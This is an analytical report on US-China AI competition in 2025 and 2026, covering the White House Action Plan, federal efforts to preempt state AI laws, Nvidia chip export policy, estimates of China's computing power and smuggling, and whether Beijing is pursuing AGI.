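The White House published the Action Plan on 23 July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. The plan begins by declaring that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and it predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits.

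Biden's officials had tried to keep China's chips as far behind as possible, while Trump's wanted the world to buy American technology, which was how Sacks defined winning. One reason was that several of them did not expect AGI soon, and market share is a more sensible goal if no breakthrough is about to settle the contest. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", a judgement that now looks wrong itself.

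The goal also suits companies with something to sell. Transformer notes that Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz and that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, came from Scale AI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Transformer has a stake too, since its main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic, which favours a different strategy.

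In the plan, the White House told agencies to remove rules that hold AI back and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding federal money, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). It also ordered the removal of references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's AI risk guidance, as Arbel and Tokson report. Alongside this deregulation, it promised research on how models work inside, tests of their security risks and measures against biological weapons. Anthropic welcomed the testing and the help with data centres, but still wanted strict export controls and a requirement that developers be open about safety.

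#### Data centres, exports and a share of Intel

Trump had presented the largest project, Stargate, at the White House on 21 January. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX planned to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, mainly for OpenAI's use. The money was private, and Trump offered to use emergency declarations to help the companies get electricity faster.

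DeepSeek made investors question such spending. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, told Meyer that if a fast follower could capture much of the gain for far less money, being at the frontier might not be worth the price. He also noticed a conflict in Trump's policy. A week after announcing Stargate, Trump threatened tariffs of up to 100 percent on chips from Taiwan, including the Nvidia chips that Stargate needed.

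On the day the Action Plan came out, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of the whole American AI stack. Groups of companies could propose complete packages, and the government would support the ones it chose with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. There was a separate dispute over whether American companies should also sell their chips to China.

In August 2025 the government bought about 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion was CHIPS Act money that the Biden administration had awarded to Intel but not yet paid, and the rest came from a programme to make secure chips for the military. The government had already promised Intel the money, so the deal gave taxpayers a share of the company without adding to the subsidy. It also released Intel from construction milestones it had to meet to receive the grants, which made little sense if the aim was to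 have more advanced chips made in America.

### The fight over state laws

Andreessen Horowitz had already cited the race with China in 2024 to oppose SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers test their most powerful models for catastrophic risks before releasing them. The firm paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train. V3 used about a thirtieth of that computation and, on DeepSeek's figures, less than a tenth of the money. The bill would therefore have exempted an American start-up using DeepSeek's methods, and the burden would have fallen on a handful of the richest companies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting mainly that it judged models by their size and cost rather than their use. A year later he signed a milder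 law, SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. A trade group called the moratorium "important in the race against China", and advertisements warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand". Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, wanted to beat China by innovating faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

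On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. It would have covered far more than frontier models, including state laws on deepfakes, automated hiring and the imitation of musicians' voices. Some of these laws may be clumsy, but repealing them would do little to help an American lab train a better model than DeepSeek's.

After this defeat the industry put more money into elections. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political committee that raised over $100 million. Transformer reports that it promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two committees, one for California and one for candidates in other states. Meta also funds the American Edge Project, whose chief executive warned that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".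 Anthropic took the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

Trump returned to state AI laws in December 2025 with an executive order declaring that American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". A president cannot cancel state laws by decree, and OpenAI had acknowledged in its submission that overriding them would take an act of Congress. So Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with laws it considered onerous. He also asked his advisers to draft a national law for Congress, and exempted state laws on child safety.

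A month later, Sacks warned that America could lose the race if it had "1,200 different AI laws in the states", as Fortune (2026) reported. State legislators introduced about that many AI bills in 2025, but the National Conference of State Legislatures counted around 100 measures that passed.

Many of Trump's voters disagree with Sacks. Fortune (2026) reported that technology billionaires persuaded Trump in May 2026 to back away from a new executive order on AI, although much of his movement favours regulation. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, said the Silicon Valley faction had won for now but that opinion was hardening against it on both the left and the right.

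### How the argument sounded in the Senate

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied how ideas like these entered the Senate, using about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, divided the transcripts into statements of one to six lines, and grouped these into themes.

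Industry witnesses, and then senators, repeatedly expressed three beliefs. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits, and the second was that nobody can stop it. Both Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, and Senator Cory Booker spoke of a genie that would not go back into the bottle. Leach calls the third "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies build American values into their technology and that regulating them heavily would be un-American. Dally told senators to weigh security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party, and asked how to promote AI that strengthens democracy.

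Leach gives examples of each theme but no counts, so it is hard to tell how common the themes were or how often witnesses contradicted them. The share of industry witnesses is also unclear, because Leach counts ten but gives the total number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another. Senators who agreed with a witness may also have held the same view before the hearing. Many in Congress had been worrying about Chinese AI since at least 2018, when Congress created the NSCAI.

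Witnesses at these hearings did not always use the race as an argument against regulation. In May 2023 Sam Altman proposed to the subcommittee that an agency license the most powerful models. In May 2025 he asked another Senate committee for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". DeepSeek had emerged between the two hearings, but a president who disliked regulation had also taken office.

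### Does regulation cost America its lead?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the industry's bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice": win first, and deal with the risks afterwards. For that to make sense, he argues, three things must be true:

1. A burst of unregulated speed produces a lead that lasts.
2. Regulation slows companies enough to matter.
3. Being first adds more to a country's security than careless development takes away.

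Abiri rejects all three. Like Arbel and Tokson, he thinks methods spread too quickly for a lead to last more than months. He also argues that unregulated development makes cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI more likely for everyone, including the winner. If each country drops its safeguards for fear that the other will, both end up less safe, which he calls mutually assured deregulation.

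A short lead can also be an argument against regulation, however. If the United States is only three to six months ahead, a law that delays each new model by three months would use up at least half of its lead. Abiri answers that such a brief lead is not worth much. This is true if AI improves steadily, but less so if the first lab to automate its own research gains a growing advantage, as Amodei suspected. Abiri accepts that the value of a temporary lead depends entirely on what the country would do with it.

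Abiri's evidence that regulation does not slow innovation is weaker, and most of it comes from outside AI. A survey in which investors asked for regulatory clarity was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. British financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision got to market 40 percent sooner than firms going through the normal approval process, and the American drug regulator cut its median review from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let it charge companies fees and set deadlines. The British and American examples show that well-run regulation is faster than badly run regulation, but neither compares regulation with no regulation. Abiri also cites a counterexample: after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, banks' costs rose by over $50 billion a year, and small banks suffered most.

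The industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws is partly compatible with all this. Fifty sets of definitions and paperwork could cost a small company a lot without making anyone safer. Abiri's best examples involve a single regulator with clear procedures, so they support one federal standard better than fifty state ones. But the 2025 moratorium would have removed state laws without replacing them with a federal standard, and OpenAI offered a voluntary arrangement. Laws such as SB 53 apply only to the largest developers, which can most easily afford to comply.

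The companies also had to show that state laws would delay them by months, and the number of bills is not evidence of that. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and American companies have since released their strongest models. The law may still have delayed them, but not by enough to stop the fastest progress in the industry's history.

#### The rules in China

China was already regulating its AI companies when Sacks asked whether it would restrain them and answered, "Obviously not." Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public may have to pass a security assessment, register its algorithm and keep the service's answers in line with "core socialist values". Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

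These rules have caused delays. Regulators held up Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months in 2023, which equals Sacks's higher estimate of the American lead. Abiri reports that most leading models later won approval within weeks, once the paperwork became routine, and by March 2025 the government had registered 346 services.

China has also relaxed its rules to help its companies compete. The draft of the 2023 measures required a licence for every service and a guarantee that everything a model produced would be true, but officials dropped both requirements. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, thinks China's approach is deliberately lenient and may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. The rules are strict mainly about politics. They apply only to services for the public, so a lab can train a model and use it internally without approval.

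In the 2024 hearings, Rijul Gupta, who ran a deepfake-detection company, urged senators not to copy China's state-driven regulation, which he said did serious harm. Within a year, Sacks was arguing for light regulation because, he said, China had no regulation.

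## 2025 and 2026: Whether to sell American AI chips to China

Trump wanted the world to run on American technology, but his advisers and Congress disagreed about whether that should include China. Nvidia and several officials argued that selling chips to Chinese companies would keep the United States ahead by making those companies dependent on American suppliers. Anthropic, former Biden officials and many members of Congress argued that the same sales would end the American lead, because compute was what China lacked most. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the Trump administration blocked the sale of one chip, allowed it again in exchange for a share of the revenue, and then approved a much better one. The Chinese government kept Chinese companies from buying most of the chips the administration had allowed.

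### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay just within Biden's 2023 limits. It calculates slowly, but its fast memory suits inference (running a trained model). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell any more, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use.

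In July the administration promised to grant the licences after all. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. He also linked the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, so keeping America ahead in AI was not the only motive.

In August Trump announced that the government would take 15 percent of the revenue from chip sales to China. The plan was legally doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Later that month Nvidia told investors that no regulation had yet put the arrangement into effect, according to AlphaStreet's transcript of the call.

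Chinese regulators had meanwhile summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20. Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China* reports that over the following months they discouraged the country's largest technology companies from using the chip, and banned some from using it. Nvidia had told investors it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the quarter to October if the political problems were resolved, but it sold about $50 million worth, according to TrendForce.

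In October the Senate added the GAIN AI Act to its version of the annual defence bill. The act would have required companies to offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy many of these chips, supported it. Nvidia opposed it, saying that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones. The White House also opposed the act, and congressional negotiators left it out of the final bill in December.

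That same month Trump approved sales of the H200 to selected Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more memory. On the government's measure, it scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2023 limit and nearly seven times the H20's score. Nvidia had also asked to sell its newer Blackwell chips, but Trump never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

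The Commerce Department wrote the policy into its rules in January 2026, replacing a presumption that it would refuse export licences with a review of each application on its merits. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sellers could not reduce the supply available to American customers, which was the concern behind the GAIN AI Act, and could ship China at most half as many chips as they sold for use in the United States. The chips also had to enter the US for testing by an independent laboratory, which allowed the government to collect its 25 percent as an import tariff. Such a tariff is easier to defend in court than a tax on exports.

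By May 2026 the department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each. Nvidia had not delivered any, partly because Beijing had advised the buyers to hold back, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). The first shipments made up less than 1 percent of the $89 billion in quarterly data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported in August, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026). In the next quarter Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips. On 17 November Colette Kress, a senior Nvidia executive, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

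Around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong at the time, awaiting Chinese import approval, according to two people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. The stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because even at $20,000 a chip it would be worth $12 billion, five times the sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Either Nvidia has not yet counted most of these chips as sales to China, or there are fewer of them than the two people said.

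### The case for selling

David Sacks made the main strategic argument for selling. He argued that if Chinese companies could buy good American chips, they would order fewer from Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon, which would then have less money and less reason to catch up with Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes the resulting policy as managed access, in which the United States sells China an older chip and withholds the newest ones.

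Software adds to the dependence. Developers write programs for Nvidia's chips with its CUDA tools, and moving those programs to Huawei's chips takes a lot of work. Developers who stay with Nvidia also make its products better by finding faults and suggesting improvements. Nvidia told investors that America's technology could become the world's standard "if we race and compete globally". Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

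Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument. It once held about 95 percent of China's market for advanced chips and earned 13 percent of its revenue there, and Jensen Huang estimated that China's AI market would be worth $50 billion in 2026. The US government also stood to collect a quarter of the proceeds and could use the chips as leverage in trade talks.

Supporters of sales also repeat the industry's 2022 complaint that lost sales leave less money for research, but Nvidia has since grown enormously with almost no sales to China. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, its revenue was $96.2 billion, 106 percent more than a year earlier, and its profit was $54 billion. In November, after Washington restricted foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers, Kress said that Nvidia had enough backlogged orders to keep total revenue from suffering, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia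 Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Chinese sales would matter more to Nvidia's research if demand elsewhere collapsed.

The argument about Huawei has a similar problem, because Huawei already has more customers than it can supply. Shilov (2026) reported in September, in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, that the company had shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because Chinese demand exceeded its output. If a company sells everything it can make, a new competitor does not immediately reduce its sales. H200 imports might even free some of Huawei's chips for export, and those chips would compete for the foreign customers that Sacks wanted American companies to win.

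Over time, imports could still hurt Huawei by lowering its prices or keeping Chinese programmers on CUDA. Beijing seems to think so. Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reports concern that imports would slow the domestic industry, and a proposal to make companies buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with every H200. CNA, citing The Information, reports that in July 2026 Chinese officials told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prefer Chinese chips for inference. If Beijing can enforce that division, it gets American chips for the work Huawei does worst and reserves the rest of the market for Huawei. China would then gain compute without becoming as dependent as Sacks hoped.

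### The case for denying

Chris McGuire, who worked on Biden's National Security Council, called these chips "the one thing holding China back in AI" and said exporting large numbers of them would be a significant strategic mistake. An analysis from his think tank, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029. It predicted that the chips would help Chinese labs close the gap with American models and let China build data centres abroad that compete with American ones.

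CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are meant to limit China's AI, so it is a mistake to judge them by the health of China's chip industry. On this view, controls that make Huawei stronger could still succeed if Chinese labs have too little compute in the years that matter most.

The people and companies making this case also have interests at stake. McGuire is defending a policy that his former colleagues designed. Anthropic competes with the labs that would use the chips. Microsoft and Amazon would have had priority for chips under the GAIN AI Act, and both design AI chips that compete with Nvidia's.

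Huang replied that China already has enough compute to build frontier AI. In a podcast interview quoted in ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, he said that China makes 60 percent of the world's mainstream chips and has enough energy to connect four or ten times as many of them. But ChinaTalk points out that mainstream chips include the ones in cars and washing machines, which are useless for training large models. Huang's reply also weakens his own case for selling, since Chinese companies with enough compute would have little reason to depend on Nvidia.

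### How much compute China has

Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on each chip's top speed relative to an Nvidia H100. ChinaTalk's count was about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with 90 percent confidence that the true figure was between 1.8 million and 4.8 million. Foreign chips that Chinese companies bought legally made up about 460,000 of these, and smuggled chips about 450,000. Most of the rest were Chinese-made chips or chips that Chinese companies used remotely in other countries.

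ChinaTalk then estimated the total again from the work that Chinese AI systems do, and also got 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This agreement is limited support for the figure, because the second estimate depends heavily on an assumption about how many chips are in use. ChinaTalk calculated that the work required about 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumed that only 20 percent of China's chips were working at any moment. If 10 percent were working, the total would be 5.6 million, and if 30 percent were, it would be 1.9 million.

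The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. It also estimates which companies own the chips.

| Estimate | What it counts | China's share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by owner | Chips owned by Chinese companies at the end of 2025, without smuggled ones | Just over 5% |
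| Epoch AI, by location | Chips that ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made ones | About 10% |
| ChinaTalk | Chips in China and chips that Chinese companies use abroad | About 12.5% |

China is far behind in all three. They can also be used to gauge how much H200 sales would matter, since an H200 counts as one H100-equivalent.

| Number of H200s | Where the number comes from | Addition to ChinaTalk's 2.8 million |
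|---|---|---|
| Under 200,000 | Beijing's reported limit in July 2026 | Under 7% |
| 600,000 | Reported stockpile in Hong Kong | 21% |
| 750,000 | Ten American licences, used in full | 27% |
| 3 million | CFR's scenario | 107% |

CFR's warning therefore depends on China buying far more chips than either government had approved by late 2026. The approved quantities could still matter to a particular lab, because 75,000 H200s in one place would make one of China's largest AI data centres.

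China can also build up computing power by buying many weaker chips. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. John Moolenaar anticipated this problem in a December 2025 letter to Lutnick and proposed limiting China's total AI compute to 10 percent of America's, regardless of chip type. By Epoch AI's figures, China already has about 14 percent. ChinaTalk argues that Moolenaar worries too much about weak chips, because they are hard to combine for training.

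#### Horinger and Colossus 2

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated for Epoch AI that one of China's largest AI sites, in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment on the roofs to estimate how much heat it could remove, and so how much power the computers inside could use. From this and Huawei's sales figures, they worked out that the buildings probably contained about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

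Horinger has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or 12 percent at the top of the range. To match Colossus 2, Huawei would need about 1.5 million 910Cs, but it had sold only about 907,000 by the end of March 2026. Cheap electricity does not solve that problem, contrary to what Huang suggested.

Another data centre in Inner Mongolia, which ByteDance may own and use, is larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts its computing capacity at 123,000 H100-equivalents and projects that it will reach 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027. That would be about a third of Colossus 2's current capacity, and enough for a very large training run.

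### What Huawei can make

Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, and SemiAnalysis put its 2025 output at 805,000. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so the gap in computing power is larger. Huawei's 2026 chips would equal 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, less than 4 percent of the 23 million for Nvidia's own. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

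Memory is the main limit on Huawei's production of AI chips. Before the December 2024 controls, Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of it in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the year's 1.5 million Ascend chips have high-bandwidth memory made in China. Half of the 1.5 million use slower memory, and the rest depend on the stockpile or on smuggling. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

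Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production. Nvidia would still be far ahead, but China would produce more than half as much compute in a year as Nvidia does now. So Ding's worry about a Chinese chip industry that later controls can't reach could come true around 2030.

Huawei compensates for its slow chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips, while Huawei planned to ship in late 2026 systems that link up to 8,192. But in a system that large, distant chips share congested connections, so performance depends heavily on the software. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with on-site help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

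Huawei's chips have done better at inference. In December 2026 TechNode reported that Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model, and that DeepSeek had published the code it uses to run the model on them. Other companies can build on that code. Sacks feared that export controls would help Huawei in this way, because Chinese developers with few alternatives would improve its software.

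Some Chinese companies can also train large models without Nvidia chips, so the export controls raise the cost of training but no longer make it impossible. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a food-delivery company, that it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. China AI Dispatch considers this a serious challenge to controls designed to prevent such training, but adds that a finished model does not show the training was cheap or efficient.

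#### What Chinese companies say about the shortage

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026, Chinese AI leaders were lowering expectations of overtaking American labs, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, complained that month that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. Zhang Yuchun, a manager at the Chinese cloud company SuperCloud, said that leading Chinese models still relied on Nvidia for training, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025).

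People who want Beijing to approve imports have a reason to stress the shortage, and Huawei has a reason to play it down. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that an executive at the company claimed in August 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American curbs. Prices are stronger evidence than either side's claims. By the end of October 2026, an unofficial seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan, about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Buyers would not pay that if Huawei's chips were just as good, though the price reflects Beijing's import limits as well as Washington's controls.

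### Smuggled and rented chips

Smugglers typically buy servers through companies in a third country and send them on to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling. Quartz describes a smuggler who handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 a chip.

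Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. Indictments and news reports account for nearly 300,000, which is close to the low end of the range. The higher estimates depend on assumptions about how much smuggling goes unnoticed. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of 140,000.

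Nvidia long denied that its restricted chips were reaching China. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* reports that the company said it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" after the Financial Times found that dealers had sold at least $1 billion worth of them there within three months. Kessler contradicted Huang on this, and in December 2026 Huang acknowledged to senators that some chips were getting through.

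A Chinese company can use American chips without smuggling them by renting them in a foreign data centre. The controls apply to shipping chips to China, and a rented chip never goes there, so renting was legal for most of this period. Cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* describes the total as unknown. ChinaTalk gives this as one of the two main reasons its own count is so uncertain. When Washington moved to restrict such data centres in November 2026, the investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rules might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, which suggests the rental business was already very large.

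Renting chips to Chinese labs arguably serves Sacks's purpose better than selling them. A lab that rents still depends on American hardware and software, and Washington can order the cloud company to cut off the lab's access, but it cannot switch off an H200 that Nvidia has sold to Alibaba. The lab would still keep any model it had trained on the rented chips.

### Why it is hard to tell whether the controls work

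Huawei built its leading chip of 2025 with processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so for years its output reflected what Chinese companies had acquired before the export rules took effect or despite them. Epoch AI assumes that it takes five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing a chip, and another four from selling the chip to using it. Construction adds further delay, as Huawei's buildings in Horinger took about two years from the start of the shell to full operation.

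The rules also kept changing. Washington restricted the H20 and then allowed it again within four months, and by 2026 Beijing was blocking chips that Washington had approved. If Alibaba was short of H200s that summer, the Chinese government was more directly responsible than the American one.

The effect of the export controls is hard to measure because no one can observe how China would have done without them. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies' share of the world's compute had fallen over time, as supporters of the controls would expect. But the share might have fallen anyway, because American technology companies were buying chips so quickly. The quality of Chinese models is also inconclusive evidence. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year while the United States kept its advantage in total compute, which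 also determines how many people and businesses can use AI at once.

Supporters of sales would have to show that Chinese companies invest less in Huawei's chips when they can buy Nvidia's, and that this sets China back more than the extra compute helps its labs. The H20 offers a partial test. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, and Huawei's shipments still grew by almost 60 percent that year, though they might have grown faster without the competition.

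Supporters of denying China chips would have to show that Chinese labs could not make up the missing compute through renting, smuggling or better methods, and that more chips would have led to better models or wider use of AI. Evidence from after 2026 should be clearer, because Huawei will have used up its foreign memory and new American rules restrict renting. But Chinese memory production is growing quickly, and if Beijing lets in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, it will again be hard to tell what the controls achieved.

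## 2025 and 2026: Whether China is running the same race

A chip shortage limits China's AI companies, but what their government wants from them is a separate question. Many Americans who call for an American lead assume that Beijing also wants to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate its rivals. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned about race rhetoric in 2018, disputed this in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

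He does not dismiss superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which he finds it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. But he doubts whether China is trying to gain that advantage first. If such an advantage is possible, frightening China into competing for it would be dangerous.

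Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke give evidence for this view in The Wire China. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon and consider today's methods a promising step but probably not enough to reach it. China's leaders mainly want AI to help the economy move away from low-cost exports. When Zhipu and DeepSeek released models in 2024 that matched Western ones, the government responded by promoting adoption, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Manhattan Project. They conclude that the race to AGI is between American companies, which use fear of China to justify it.

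RAND reached a similar view of Beijing's priorities in *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy. It found that officials in Beijing talk about AI less abstractly than those in Washington and focus on its economic and industrial uses, though they also want it to strengthen the military.

### What Beijing's plans contain

In August 2025 the State Council published *Opinions of the State Council* (2025), which sets out the AI+ Initiative, a programme to spread AI through the economy and society by 2035. The programme covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025), the State Council wants the penetration rate of "intelligent terminals" and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Terminals include phones and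 computers with AI features, so China could get much of the way to these targets as people replace old devices. *Opinions of the State Council* does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026, does mention general AI. Five-year plans are among China's most authoritative policy documents and guide officials' budgets and careers. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), published in AI Safety in China by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, counts 30 mentions of AI in the new plan. It finds that the previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, while the new one is about using it productively.

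China's 15th Five-Year Plan mentions general AI at the end of a sentence encouraging several kinds of AI research. In Euclera's English translation, China will be "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". But the Chinese sentence, as reproduced in the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, has no word for "actively". The Chinese term for AGI is also vaguer than the English one and can mean general-purpose AI. In *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, Trivium China calls the phrase the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. It takes "explore" as a sign that Beijing is not yet convinced that building ever-larger models is the only route.

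The planners used much stronger language about other goals. They want "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in chips, machine tools and basic software, under a heading about victory in battle. In AI, they want to "seize strategic advantages" in industrial applications. In a box on brain science, they do promise to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system", which is firmer than "exploring". But this goal is listed alongside research on brain diseases and neural sensors, with no budget or deadline. It is also very different from the language models that American labs are scaling up.

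#### Whether the state has pooled its chips

A government that was serious about reaching AGI first would probably concentrate its scarce chips in one place. Transformer reports no concerted move by China to do this. RAND describes a National Integrated Computing Network that pools computing resources across public and private data centres. According to the Five-Year Plan, the network is supposed to monitor spare capacity, match it to demand and lower costs for small businesses, so it seems meant to spread computing power among many users rather than concentrate it on developing AGI.

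The Chinese state has often spread computing power too widely instead of concentrating it. RAND criticised the inefficient allocation of chips to companies. In January 2026 President Xi Jinping warned provincial governments against reckless spending on AI, after earlier enthusiasm had left data centres idle, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026). State planners want feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which could support a national AGI project but could equally serve thousands of ordinary customers.

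### What Chinese companies want to build

The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, say they are trying to build AGI, according to Transformer. American Affairs reports that the chief executives of Zhipu and Moonshot intend to get there by scaling up language models, which is also the American approach. NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* describes a September 2025 keynote that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave under a giant screen reading "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence".

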